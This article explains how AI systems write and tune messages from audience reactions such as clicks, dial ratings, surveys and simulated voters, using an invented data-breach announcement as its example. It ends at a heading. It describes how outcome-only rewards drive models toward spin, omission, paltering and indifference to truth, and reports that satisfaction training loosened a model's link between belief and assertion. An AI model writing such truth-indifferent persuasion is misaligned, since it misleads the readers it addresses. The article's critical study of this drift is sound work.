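# AI communication tuned to live audience reaction, and its drift toward spin

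## What it means to tune a message to its audience's reaction

Message testing means measuring how people react to different versions of a message in order to choose among them. Advertisers, political campaigns and public-relations offices did this with polls and market research long before they had AI. A person had to write each version, so there were never many. Large language models, AI systems that learn to write by training on huge amounts of text, have removed that limit. The marketing professor Wreeto Kar said in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) that a marketer can now write fifty versions of an email in the time one used to take.

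Some organisations also measure reactions to one batch of messages and use them to write the next. They usually measure approval, clicks or changes of opinion, none of which shows whether the audience came away with accurate beliefs.

### The loop

In outline the process has five steps.

1. Someone supplies facts and a goal, such as selling a pair of shoes or explaining a delay.
2. A language model writes several variants.
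3. An audience receives them. It may consist of customers, survey respondents or AI models that stand in for people.
4. The system turns the audience's reaction into a number.
5. That number determines which variants go out more widely and, in some systems, how the model writes the next ones. The process then returns to step 2.

The process takes in the facts only at the start, but it takes in audience reaction every round. Unless someone adds a step that checks the text against the facts, nothing in the loop corrects a variant that has drifted from them.

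Versions of this loop already run at scale. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model at Meta that suggests rewordings of an advertiser's own text. The advertiser chooses up to five versions, and Meta's delivery system favours those that perform best. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar model, tuned on live click data and deployed on a large shopping platform. Braze, which sells customer-messaging software, offers AI agents that choose the wording, timing and frequency of messages for each customer. An ordinary test ends when one variant wins, but according to Mills, in *The Creative Risk of AI-Powered Marketing*, the Braze agents keep revising their choices as each person's behaviour changes.

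People still set the goals and limits in these systems, but they cannot read everything that goes out. In one campaign for its own webinars, Braze (2026) tested 53,475 combinations of message elements on 60,000 contacts, or about one contact per combination.

The system can use the number in step 4 just to select messages, sending more of what scored well without changing the model. Kar's method is close to this. It predicts how a new email will do from the results of similar past emails, and it sets aside any draft too unlike the company's past emails to predict. When Kar's team asked the language model to pick its own five best drafts, they predicted from the past data that those picks would do poorly. The team therefore used the model to write drafts and the record of customer reactions to judge them, and a marketer made the final choice.

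Reinforcement learning (RL) goes further by changing the model itself. Training scores each of the model's outputs with a number, called a reward, and adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. To build AdLlama, Jiang and colleagues collected pairs of past ads that differed only in their text, noted which version drew more clicks per view, and trained a second model on those pairs to score new text. They then trained AdLlama to write text that earned high scores. An outcome-only reward measures a message's effect on the audience but not how the message achieved it.

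### An invented case

Suppose a company has to announce a data breach. The company and the breach are fictional, and the facts are these:

- Attackers took 40,000 customer records.
- The company had encrypted the passwords in those records but not the addresses.
- It took 19 days to detect the theft.
- It has still not repaired one of the affected systems.

A language model receives these facts and writes many versions of the announcement. Test readers then report how reassured they feel, and the model bases its next round of drafts on the most reassuring ones.

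### What the score might stand for

Reassurance is a kind of approval, or audience sentiment, which is how favourably people react to a message or its sender. The company could instead have scored its drafts on engagement, changed opinion or belief accuracy. Engagement is what people do, such as opening the email or clicking a link in it. Changed opinion is the difference between what people thought before and after reading, for instance about whether the company deserves their business. Belief accuracy is how closely people's beliefs match the facts after reading.

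Only belief accuracy depends on the truth. If the company had in fact repaired every system, and the same readers had reacted the same way to the same draft, the scores for approval, engagement and changed opinion would not change. But the score for belief accuracy would, because someone has to check the readers' answers against the facts.

A message's truthfulness can affect the other scores indirectly. A reader who already knows about the unrepaired system will think less of a message that hides it, and a customer who finds out in six months may leave. But most readers of a breach notice can't check it, and a score taken on the day they read it misses anything they learn later.

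Belief accuracy is also harder to measure than clicks, which pushes organisations away from it. Clicks are recorded automatically, whereas a test of belief accuracy needs a list of facts, a set of questions and people willing to answer them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge a milder compromise of the same sort. Advertisers really want purchases, but purchases are so rare that the data are noisy, so the team trained on clicks.

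### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Clicks are a proxy here, a measurable stand-in for what somebody actually wants. The standard warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original remark that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular wording came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

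Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways the link between proxy and goal can break. The breach announcement can illustrate all four if its goal is for customers to understand what happened.

- *Regressional:* the draft with the top reassurance score owes part of that score to luck and to features that have nothing to do with understanding, so picking it means picking those too.
- *Extremal:* among ordinary drafts the more reassuring ones may well be the clearer ones, but among the most reassuring drafts of all this relationship may no longer hold, because the extra comfort comes from leaving out bad news.
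- *Causal:* the company raises the score by a route that bypasses the goal, for example by adding a warm greeting from the chief executive.
- *Adversarial:* another party with its own aims works on the measure, as an outside agency might if its fee depended on the score.

Selection alone can cause the regressional and extremal failures. A company that never retrains its model, but sends out only the best-scoring draft, is still exposed to both.

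Not every proxy fails. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy, and work out how the average value of G changes among cases with higher and higher M. If G and ξ both follow bell curves and G varies more than ξ, pushing up the proxy keeps pushing up the goal, which they call the benign form. If the two are also independent, G's share of the gain equals its share of the variance. With a variance of 3 for the goal and 1 for the discrepancy, G rises by about three-quarters of any rise in M. In the weak form, the goal stalls short of its maximum. In the strong form, it sinks towards its minimum. In their example of the strong form, very large discrepancies occur fairly often, and large discrepancies go with low values of the goal.

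The breach announcement plausibly meets the second of these conditions. Here ξ is the part of a reader's reassurance that their understanding does not explain. It will be greatest in drafts that omit the stolen addresses or the unrepaired system, which are also the drafts that leave customers knowing least. It would take experiments to find out whether real messages behave like this, and how badly.

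Goodhart's law also applies only when whoever runs the loop wants something other than the proxy. If a company wants calm customers and does not mind how they become calm, its score measures exactly what it wants, and the harm falls on the readers.

### Adapting, misleading and lying

Fitting a message to its audience is not dishonest in itself. Manson's *The Ethics of Spin* draws on four maxims from the philosopher Paul Grice, which speakers have to follow if others are to understand them. They should be truthful and have evidence for what they say, give as much information as the occasion requires and no more, keep to what is relevant, and be clear. All of these except truthfulness depend on who is listening. When the company says it had encrypted the passwords, a security engineer and a retired customer need different explanations of what that means. If a test shows that half the readers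 take "encrypted" to mean "stolen", the company ought to rewrite the sentence, because tuning it to that reaction leaves people better informed.

Tuning a message becomes a problem when the changes move readers' beliefs away from the facts. This can happen in several ways, which codes and laws treat differently.

The core meaning of **lying** is fairly settled. Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies by making a statement to someone else that he believes is false, intending the other person to believe it. A spokesman who knows about the theft and writes that no customer data left the building is lying. Because the definition depends on the speaker's belief, even a true statement is a lie if he thinks it is false and intends the other person to believe it.

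**Fabrication** is stating as fact something that the available evidence does not contain. For example, it would be fabrication to write that the attackers have since deleted the data, because none of the company's four facts is about whether they did. A claim can be a fabrication even if the writer doesn't believe it is false, and even if it turns out to be true.

Time defines **omission** as choosing not to disclose relevant information. Leaving the unrepaired system out of a notice is an example. Most philosophers do not count omissions as lies, because the speaker has made no statement, but a minority define lying broadly enough to include them.

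**Paltering** is using true statements to create a false impression. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues distinguish it from lying, because every statement in it is true, and from omission, because the speaker actively misleads. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she went out with him last night. The company would be paltering if a customer asked whether her data were safe and it replied only that it had encrypted all the passwords.

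**Spin** is selecting, ordering or wording material so that the audience believes something more favourable than the known facts support, even if every sentence is true. An announcement that opens with the encrypted passwords, leaves the stolen addresses to the last line and never gives the 19 days is spin. In the working paper *Making Sense of Spin*, Manson (2012) defines the term more widely, as selective claim-making for promotional effect, which need not deceive anyone. In one of his examples, most crimes have fallen by at least 5%, assault has risen by 2% and the overall rate is down by 1%. The government's press officer announces that crime has fallen again, while the opposition's complains that nobody is stopping the rise in violent crime. Both statements are spin by Manson's definition, but by the narrower one they are spin only if they lead their audiences to believe something the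 figures don't support, for instance that every kind of crime has fallen.

The narrower definition is easier to apply when an AI writes the message. Lying requires a belief and an intention, and it is hard to say whether a language model has either. Researchers can check what readers believe after reading a message, and whether the facts support it, without settling that question.

### Indifference to truth

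Harry Frankfurt's concept of bullshit fits the loop better than any of these. In *On bullshit*, the philosopher (1988) argued that the essence of bullshit is indifference to how things really are. He illustrates this with a story about Ludwig Wittgenstein, who visited a friend in a nursing home after she had her tonsils out. She said she felt like a dog that had been run over, and he replied in disgust that she had no idea how such a dog feels. She was not lying or mistaken about her feelings. As Frankfurt reads the story, Wittgenstein was bothered that she was not even trying to get it right.

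A bullshitter says whatever suits the purpose, true or not, whereas a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to steer people away from it. Frankfurt found his clearest examples of bullshit in advertising, public relations and politics, where skilled people use polling and market research to get every word right. He was describing message testing decades before machines could write the messages.

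An optimiser rewarded only for outcomes closely resembles Frankfurt's bullshitter, who has no interest in whether what he says is true. If a true sentence and a false one reassure readers equally, they earn the same reward, so training does not favour either. One objection is that the bullshitter hides his indifference to truth, while a model may have nothing to hide. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, answer that one can judge a model by the outcomes it favours in practice and by its internal estimate of what is true. The objection matters less for the loop as a whole, because the people who chose the score do have a purpose and send the result out as information.

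Liang and colleagues also measured this with their Bullshit Index, which compares the probability a model internally assigns to a statement with whether the model asserts it. An honest model scores near 0, and so does a consistent liar, because its claims still depend on its beliefs. A score near 1 means that the model's claims are unrelated to its beliefs. The index rose after models were trained for user satisfaction. Their claims depended less on their beliefs, although the beliefs themselves had not become much less accurate.

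## How audience reaction is measured, and what the measurement leaves out

Step 4 of the loop turns an audience's reaction into a number. Organisations mostly get that number from dials, survey experiments, clicks, social-media posts or, more recently, simulated people. Each method captures only part of the reaction.

### Dial testing

In a dial test, a group watches or listens to a speech or an advertisement, and each person keeps turning a knob to show how they feel about it at that moment.

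The method comes from radio. On the Princeton Radio Research Project (1937–1943), the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and the CBS executive Frank Stanton developed the Program Analyzer, or "Little Annie". Listeners pressed one of three buttons every couple of seconds to register how satisfied they were, and the researchers combined the presses into a graph of the whole programme. Later versions replaced the buttons with a dial of 9 or 100 points, with neutral in the middle. In *Public Opinion, Thinly Sliced and Served Hot*, the communication scholar Gordon Mitchell (2015) traces a direct line from these machines to the Perception Analyzer, now a leading brand.

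The Perception Analyzer came out in 1985, according to *The Tech Behind Political Message Testing*, an account by the device's maker, Dialsmith. It works with groups of 10 to 500 people, and a console reads the position of every dial once a second. In an online version, available since 2014, people move an on-screen slider while they watch a recording.

Researchers usually average the readings for each second and draw the result as a line across the video. *Dialed in* (2016), an article from James Madison University, describes how Dan Schill, a professor there, does this for CNN. His groups of undecided voters turn their dials between 1 and 100 during a debate, and he follows the average to see which arguments appeal to them.

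An average rating doesn't show how much the audience disagrees. If half the room is at 90 and the other half at 10, the average is 50, the same as if nobody cared either way.

Second-by-second scoring also favours phrases over arguments. An argument takes time because the speaker has to set out evidence, perhaps concede a point, and then draw a conclusion. The evidence alone gives listeners little reason to turn the dial up, and the concession gives them a reason to turn it down. A good phrase gets its whole reaction at once. A writer who keeps what scored well and cuts what scored badly will therefore tend to lose the reasoning. In the invented breach announcement, "we encrypted every password" would probably raise the score and "we have not yet repaired one system" would probably lower it, although customers need the second sentence more.

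The American consultant Frank Luntz built much of his reputation on dials. In a 2003 interview for PBS's *The Persuaders*, he compared them to an X-ray that picks out every word and phrase that works. He liked that they were immediate, specific and anonymous, and that they measured intensity, because he cared more about how people feel than how they think. His best-known example is the estate tax, which he renamed the "death tax". By his account, 75% of Americans then supported abolishing it.

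Luntz called the change from "estate tax" to "death tax" a clarification, since few people know what an estate is. But the federal tax applies only to estates above a high threshold, and a listener could easily take "death tax" to mean a tax on everyone who dies. A dial registers that the listener disliked the tax more under its new name, but it can't detect the misunderstanding.

He said that he gave his groups accurate facts to see which ones mattered to them, and that a communicator must never lie, because a lie destroys credibility. He thought almost anything else was acceptable. His rule still permits spin, which works by choosing facts and words for the reaction they get.

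### Mitchell's critique of the dial

Mitchell notes that researchers had doubts about dial readings long before television networks put them on screen. He quotes John Baggaley, who reviewed several uses of the method in 1987. Baggaley warned that a rating depends on what came just before it, so viewers rate a weak moment in a popular programme more leniently. Advertisements shown at the start of a test nearly always scored better than the same ones shown later.

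Baggaley also once had to stop a television producer from firing a presenter whose appearances drew low ratings. He pointed out that a presenter with little visual appeal might still be a good teacher. A programme can also score well from moment to moment and still fail at its main purpose. If that purpose is to inform people, Baggaley was describing the gap between how much viewers approve of a programme and how accurate their beliefs are.

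Mitchell mainly criticises the live broadcast of dial results. CNN began showing viewers the results as a moving line during a debate in 2007. Dial groups typically have fewer than 100 members, and organisers often pick them by loose criteria such as "undecided Ohio voters". In 2012 a CNN journalist compared Mitt Romney's high-scoring moments with Barack Obama's based on the reactions of just 39 people.

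The line also influences the people watching it. In an experiment by Steven Fein and colleagues, participants watched the 1984 debate between Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale with a fake graph of audience reaction on the screen. Those whose graph favoured Reagan rated his performance more than 15 points above Mondale's, while those whose graph favoured Mondale rated Reagan's more than 20 points below, a difference of about 36 points between the groups.

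Schill and his colleague Rita Kirk, who persuaded CNN to try the dials, defend the broadcasts as democratic and call the line one more piece of information. They argue that experiments like Fein's used college students, who may not care enough about a debate to judge it for themselves. Mitchell replies that later studies in Britain and Germany recruited from the general population and found similar effects.

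He also argues that the line teaches viewers to judge political arguments instantly. The evidence for this is weaker, and rests partly on an analogy with research on snap judgements. In one such study, people under time pressure more often mistook harmless objects for guns when a Black man held them.

A company that tests its messages in private doesn't influence viewers in this way, but it may still treat the second-by-second reactions of a small group as the opinion of a large one.

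### Randomised survey experiments

In a survey experiment, people give a considered answer after seeing a message, and researchers compare their answers with those of people who never saw it. The researchers assign people to the two groups at random, so the groups should differ only by chance beforehand. Any difference afterwards that is larger than chance would produce is an effect of the message.

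*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) presents the largest published collection of such tests in politics. It covers every experiment of the relevant kind that the testing company Swayable ran in the 2018 and 2020 US elections. The 146 experiments tested 617 advertisements from 51 campaigns on more than 500,000 respondents. Because the researchers had the full archive, no campaign could withhold an embarrassing result. All the advertisements supported Democrats or attacked Republicans, and several of the researchers worked or had worked for Swayable.

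Each respondent watched either a campaign video or a placebo, such as a public service film about texting while driving. They then rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to vote for a candidate or how favourably they saw one. The researchers converted the answers to a 100-point scale and compared the groups.

Some advertisements will look better than others by luck alone. Hewitt and colleagues therefore estimated how much the true effects varied once they had allowed for chance. For voting intention they found the following, where "downballot" means races below the presidency:

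| Elections | Average effect of one ad (points) | Standard deviation of true effects (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 downballot | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020 downballot | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020 presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The article's text originally gave the 2018 deviation as 1.5. The *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* correct this figure and five other details. None of the corrections changes a conclusion.

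These effects are small, but they vary a lot relative to their size. On average, the standard deviation was about half the size of the effect, so advertisements were commonly 50% more or less persuasive than the average one.

The researchers then tried to predict which advertisements would do well. Assistants rated each video on features that academics or consultants thought important, including its tone, its messenger, the emotions it tried to evoke, whether it offered facts, and how "pushy" it was. In 39 comparisons across elections, only one feature had a consistent, statistically significant effect. Pushier advertisements raised a candidate's favourability more in both sets of 2020 races, though not voting intention. Even the measure of pushiness was unreliable, because raters agreed poorly about what counted as pushy. With all the main features combined, the models explained at most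 39% of the variation in effects on voting intention after correction, and in one set of elections they explained none.

This unpredictability makes testing valuable. Experts mostly can't recognise a persuasive advertisement, so a campaign has to make several versions and measure how persuasive each one is, rather than rely on an expert's judgment.

Testing becomes even more valuable when a language model can write extra versions at almost no cost. If effects follow a bell curve fitted to the 2020 downballot figures, and a test always finds the best version, the best of ten advertisements would move voting intention by about 2.0 points, against an average of 1.2. The best of fifty would move it by about 2.3. The actual gain would be smaller, because real tests are noisier and fifty rewordings by one language model may differ less than fifty videos by different campaigns.

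Hewitt and colleagues concluded from simulations that a campaign should spend roughly 10–13% of its media budget on experiments. Testing mainly benefits rich campaigns, which can afford to test more and to show the winning message to more people.

Survey experiments still leave a lot out. Respondents have to watch the whole video, and they answer straight away. Hewitt and colleagues estimated that the effects of advertising are about a hundred times smaller in the field than in surveys. They assumed that all effects shrink in the same proportion, which nobody has tested directly. However, when they reanalysed other researchers' experiments on policy advertisements, the ones that did better at first also tended to do better six months later.

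The study measures voting intention and favourability, but not accuracy. Raters recorded whether an advertisement gave facts and how specific those were, but the article describes no check of whether they were true and no question about what viewers believed afterwards. So the largest archive of campaign message tests can't show whether the most persuasive advertisements were also the most misleading. It also doesn't show that voters reward facts, because advertisements that offered them did not reliably do better.

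### Clicks and social-media posts

In a click test, a company sends different versions of a message to different groups and counts how many people in each group click. The test measures the real audience in its ordinary surroundings, but it normally records only whether each person clicked.

A click shows that someone wanted to see what came next, but not why, or what they thought once they saw it. If the company in the invented breach tested subject lines, "Your account may be at risk" might get more clicks than "What happened on our systems, and what to do", but people would be clicking before they had read the announcement. Click counts also don't distinguish a customer who read and understood the whole email from one who deleted it unread, if neither clicked a link.

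Differences between versions of a message are usually small. Hewitt and colleagues cite an analysis of 4,964 experiments on website design in which the average effect was almost exactly zero. A company needs about 80,000 recipients for each version to tell a click rate of 2.0% from one of 2.2% with the usual statistical safeguards. With fewer, it will often pick a winner by luck. If a platform's delivery system determines who sees which version, the groups may differ from the start, and a higher click rate may reflect the audience rather than the wording.

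Social-media monitoring software collects what people post, without running a test, then classifies it as favourable or unfavourable and tracks the trend. According to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (April 2026), EyesOver, a program popular with Republican campaigns, scans millions of social-media sites a day. One strategist told Axios that it predicts trends extremely well, but the article gives no test of this claim.

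Continuous monitoring of posts picks up reactions that surveys don't ask about. But it covers only people who post, who may be very different from the rest of the audience. It also has no comparison group, so if posts about a company become more favorable the day after its announcement, the wording may have helped, or news coverage may have shifted to other topics.

Some campaigns also use AI to hold text conversations with voters, to hear from more people than before and sometimes to persuade them, as CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes. A campaign that does both in one conversation is changing the opinions it is trying to measure.

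### Synthetic audiences

A synthetic audience is a set of AI-simulated people whose reactions stand in for those of real ones. In the simplest version, someone gives a language model the profile of a person, such as a 52-year-old suburban Republican woman, shows it a message and asks how she would respond. They repeat this for hundreds of other profiles and add up the answers. Researchers call the method silicon sampling.

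Simulated audience reactions are predictions of what a given kind of person would say, and they can be generated as often as anyone likes. *MetaPersona* (2026) describes a way to build as many simulated people as a task needs for less than $0.50 per task. A model can write new variants of a message in seconds, and simulated reactions avoid the days or weeks it takes to find real people to respond to them.

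Campaigns were using such tools in the 2026 US midterm elections. Axios describes two that Republicans had taken up:

- Aaru builds a pool of AI agents to match the voters of an area. A campaign can poll the agents about a candidate or use them to predict how voters will respond to an advertisement.
- MiroFish takes in polling data and news stories and uses simulated people to forecast how an event, such as the end of the Iran war, would affect public opinion.

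Republicans who had used Aaru told Axios that it models a local electorate well, and does so much faster and more cheaply than a poll. Democrats were slower to adopt AI. In a survey of political consultants the month before, 64% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats used AI daily in their work, though these figures cover every kind of AI, not just simulated voters.

### Do simulated voters match real ones?

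Synthetic data can come fairly close to real polls on overall opinion. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared the two in 14 races. The synthetic data missed the final margin by 8.3 points and the polling averages missed it by 6.4, on a measure that gives extra weight to large misses. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result. But even taken at face value, a gap of about two points might not deter a campaign that wants an answer within hours.

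AI answers match real survey answers less closely below the overall totals. Campaigns & Elections' *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), an opinion piece in a trade magazine, summarises a study from the journal *Political Analysis* that compared AI answers with a long-running survey of American voters. The researchers used both the real and the simulated answers to estimate how people's characteristics and opinions relate to one another. In 48% of cases the two estimates differed significantly, and in nearly a third of those the simulated relationship ran in the opposite direction. Results also changed when the researchers reworded the prompt or repeated the exercise after a model update. However, the study used models several generations older than today's. A 2025 study in Chile got excellent results on some questions about trust, though not on all questions or for all groups.

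Research from autumn 2026 suggests that the problem persists. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) used two large surveys to examine individual respondents as well as totals. Its measures flag simulated people whose answers fall outside the range of real people's answers, or who resemble one another too closely. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) warns that when researchers have little data about a group, the simulated opinions can seem plausible but differ greatly from the group's real ones.

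Someone testing messages on a simulated audience needs to know how much a message changes opinions and whether another would change them more, as well as whether the simulated opinions match real ones. According to *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), most validation studies compare only the overall answers to each question, and people then cite these studies as evidence that simulations predict behaviour.

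Simulated people seem to be too easily swayed. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) recreated a real experiment on messages that encourage people to vote, and the simulated effects were about ten times as large as the real ones. Part of the difference arose because the simulated voters saw messages for 30 days and the real voters saw them only on election day. *Marginal Moments*, by the pollster Ipsos, reports a smaller test during a UK general election. After reading statements by local candidates, four out of five AI personas preferred a candidate from a party they had not favoured before. The real advertisements that Hewitt and colleagues studied moved voting intention by a point or two, though the tests are not directly comparable.

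Exaggerated effects would do little harm if simulated and real people still ranked messages in the same order. To check this, a campaign would have to test its own messages on real people. Otherwise it may tune them to patterns in a language model's responses.

### When a campaign might rely on them

*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for when a political party can use a simulated focus group, starting from what the party wants to learn.

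Novelli and colleagues say that finding out how voters make sense of an issue by talking to one another requires real people, however low the stakes. Language models tend to agree with whoever is talking to them, drift out of character and suppress minority views, so they can't reproduce a real discussion. Novelli added in an interview for Karpas's *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026) that models imitate average behaviour well but unusual people badly, and that in politics the people who change others' minds are often unusual.

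A simulation may help if the party only wants to compare messages. How far to trust it depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much real voter data went into the simulation. A generic chatbot persona might be enough for an internal brainstorm. For a decision with serious consequences, the party can use a simulation to help choose what to test, but it should try the message on real people before using it.

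These rules protect the party from bad evidence, provided it wants good evidence. Novelli and colleagues note that it may not. A faction could keep commissioning simulations until one supports its view, which they call "results shopping". A faction could do the same with real focus groups, but each one takes time and money, which limits how many it can commission.

The rules also don't protect voters, since a more accurate simulation would be a better tool for finding misleading messages that work. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), a paper by researchers who build these systems, warns that people could use simulated publics to test manipulative messages at scale. Simulations also miss the complaints that real customers may make to the company or a newspaper when they discover the unrepaired system, because a simulated customer's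 responses are based only on its prompt and training data.

### Testing for understanding

The same technology can serve a different purpose. *Before It Goes Public* (GovTech Singapore, September 2026) describes Echo, a tool that the Singapore government's technology agency built to help officials find out whether citizens will understand a message as intended.

The agency illustrates the problem with a British poster from January 2021 that urged people to stay at home during the pandemic. Its drawings showed women teaching children and cleaning, while the only man relaxed on a sofa. Many people took it as a message about who does the housework, and the government withdrew it within days.

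An official pastes a draft into Echo, and AI personas respond as different kinds of Singaporeans might. The agency built the personas from transcripts of real focus groups. In one trial, officials tested an announcement of $2 billion in extra support for lower-paid workers' wages over three years. A persona based on small-business owners objected to the cost and the regulatory burden. Another, the "critical intellectual", asked what would change after the three years.

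GovTech Singapore usefully distinguishes between these responses. Officials might answer the objection about cost by explaining more clearly what support employers get and when. The question about what happens after three years concerns the policy itself, so better wording can't answer it. In a loop that scored only approval, both responses would just lower the score, and the model could raise it again by no longer mentioning that the support ends.

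The agency treats the responses of Echo's personas as hypotheses to check with real people, and it wants better focus groups rather than fewer. It has not published figures on whether citizens understand the tested messages better.

A message can also mislead people who understand it exactly as intended. Suppose the company in the breach case wants customers to believe that it has fixed everything. If they all believe this, the announcement passes a test of whether people understood it as intended, but it fails a test of belief accuracy because one system is still unrepaired.

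## How an AI system learns from the reaction

Once an organisation has a score for each message, it can use the scores in four main ways. The table orders them by how deeply the audience's reaction affects the system.

| Method | What the system stores | What changes | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking a winner | One result for each variant | Which message goes out | Once, when the test ends |
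| Shifting traffic (a bandit algorithm) | Running counts of views and clicks | Each variant's share of the audience | With every batch, often within hours |
| Feeding results back through the prompt | Past messages and how they ranked | What the model writes next, though not the model itself | At the next request |
| Retraining | New values for the model's internal numbers, its weights | How the model writes from then on | Days to months per round |

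### Picking a winner

After a click test, or A/B test, the company sends the version that got the most clicks to everyone else. The test doesn't change the model that wrote the drafts, so next month's drafts will be no better than this month's.

Kar's method lets a company use results from past emails to judge new drafts. The study behind it appeared online in the *Journal of Marketing Research* on 3 August 2026. To find similar past emails, a language model turns the meaning of each email into a set of numbers. In the interview with Penn State, Kar compared this to placing the email on a map. "Free Shipping on Orders $50+" is close to "Orders Over $50 Ship Free" on the map and far from "Break Free from the Rules". If a draft has no close neighbours, the company should test it on real customers.

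*AI marketing needs customer evidence and human judgement, researchers say* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the researchers applied the method to 3.3 million observations from 34 email campaigns. The method predicted results outside its training data better than standard approaches did, but it could make no reliable prediction for a birthday greeting that differed from the retailer's usual promotions. That greeting had the strongest effect on spending, so a draft that the method can't judge may still be a good one.

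Staying close to past emails probably rules out some wild inventions, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. In the invented data breach, "We have repaired every system but one" is true and "We have repaired every system" is false, yet the two would probably be close together on the map.

### Shifting traffic while the test runs

An A/B test sends half the audience the weaker message until the test ends. Bandit algorithms reduce that share by sending more people the version that is currently ahead. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines has to divide his coins between trying each one and playing the one that has paid best so far.

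Statisticians use the term "regret" for the expected clicks lost by trying weaker variants of a message. For each person who sees the message, regret is the click rate of the best variant minus the click rate of the variant that person saw. A good bandit algorithm keeps total regret low and still finds the best variant.

A common version, Thompson sampling, gives each variant a share of the next batch equal to the probability that it is the best one. Suppose the company in the breach case sends two subject lines to 1,000 customers each. "Your account may be at risk" gets 30 clicks and "What happened on our systems, and what to do" gets 20. If the algorithm started by treating all click rates as equally likely, the probability that the first line is better is now about 92%, so about 92% of the next batch gets it. If the first line was just lucky, results from later batches would move the shares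 back.

The algorithm stores only counts and can't write anything new. But an ordinary test ends with someone looking at the winning version before sending it to everyone, and the algorithm removes that step.

The Braze agents described earlier go further by deciding separately for each customer. According to Mills, Braze says one agent can test more than a billion combinations at once. Braze also requires each campaign to set aside a random control group, whose members get random combinations of the same options. Marketers can therefore tell whether the agent does better than random selection, at least on the measure it is set to raise.

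### Feeding results back through the prompt

A language model can also use past results without retraining if someone puts them in its prompt. *CRMAgent* (2025) describes a system that does this for online shops. The prompt contains a message that performed badly, an analysis of why, several messages that did well, a summary of what made them successful, and a request for a short, persuasive rewrite. The closest thing to an accuracy rule in the prompt is an instruction to preserve the original intent. A second AI agent then rates the rewrite on how well it suits the audience and how effective it is as marketing.

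*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate version that Meta has deployed. An ordinary language model, which never changes, writes the ads. A much smaller model, the ranker, has learned from the advertiser's past A/B tests to predict which of two texts will do better.

The process starts from an ad written by a person:

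1. The language model writes five variants.
2. The ranker puts them in order.
3. The language model receives the ordered list and writes five more, aiming to beat the one at the top.
4. The ranker orders all ten.

The system repeats this many times in parallel and passes the top variant from each run to human reviewers. The variants they accept go into a live test, which uses Thompson sampling to find the winner.

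In the main experiment, 40 AI-written ads competed with 10 written by people. The six best performers were all AI-written, and the best of them drew 45.1% more engagement, meaning actions such as clicks, than the best human one. But the AI had more entries, so even if the two groups had been equally good, the top six would all have been AI-written about a quarter of the time. In two further experiments, the leads were 46.7% and 36.2%, so the pattern looks real, but some of the lead may come from having more entries. A company may not care why the AI leads, since extra entries cost almost nothing.

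The ranker was poor at picking the winner. The ad it ranked first finished 43rd out of 50. But its top 30 included five of the six ads that beat the best human one, while 30 ads chosen at random would have included between three and four on average. Lee and colleagues conclude that a company should use such a model to choose promising ads for a test and leave the final choice to real users.

### AdLlama: from past ads to a reward model

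Audience reaction changes an AI system most deeply through retraining, which alters the model that does the writing. The simplest method is to train a model to imitate past successes. Chicago Booth's *Is Email Marketing About to Be Automated?* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on an online wine retailer's most successful emails from five years. The model's emails did about as well as those written by people and cost far less.

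AdLlama, Meta's model for rewording ads, learned from unsuccessful ads as well as successful ones. For years, advertisers on Facebook had entered several versions of an ad's text by hand so that Meta's system could find the best one. Jiang and colleagues used records of these tests to build about 7 million preference pairs, in which the text with the higher click rate counts as the preferred one. The two ads in each pair had the same image, title and target audience, and each had at least 2,000 views.

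Many things besides wording affect clicks, so it is important to hold them constant. If a shop's December emails get the most clicks, a model trained on the raw figures may learn to write about snow, even though Christmas shopping caused the extra clicks. In simulations, *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025) found that training methods can go wrong when they ignore such outside causes, and that correcting for them helps.

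The model that learns from these pairs is called a reward model, and it gives each text a score, *r*. Its training used the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard way to turn scores into predictions about who will win a contest:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two texts have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of getting more clicks. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring text's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to give the actual winners the highest possible probability.

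The finished reward model picked the winner in about 57% of pairs it had not seen, where guessing would get 50%. Its accuracy was low partly because the data are noisy. An ad with 2,000 views and a click rate of 3% gets about 60 clicks, give or take 8 by chance, so some ads won by luck. A small edge can still be useful, because training pushes the model being trained in the same direction many thousands of times.

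### The training objective

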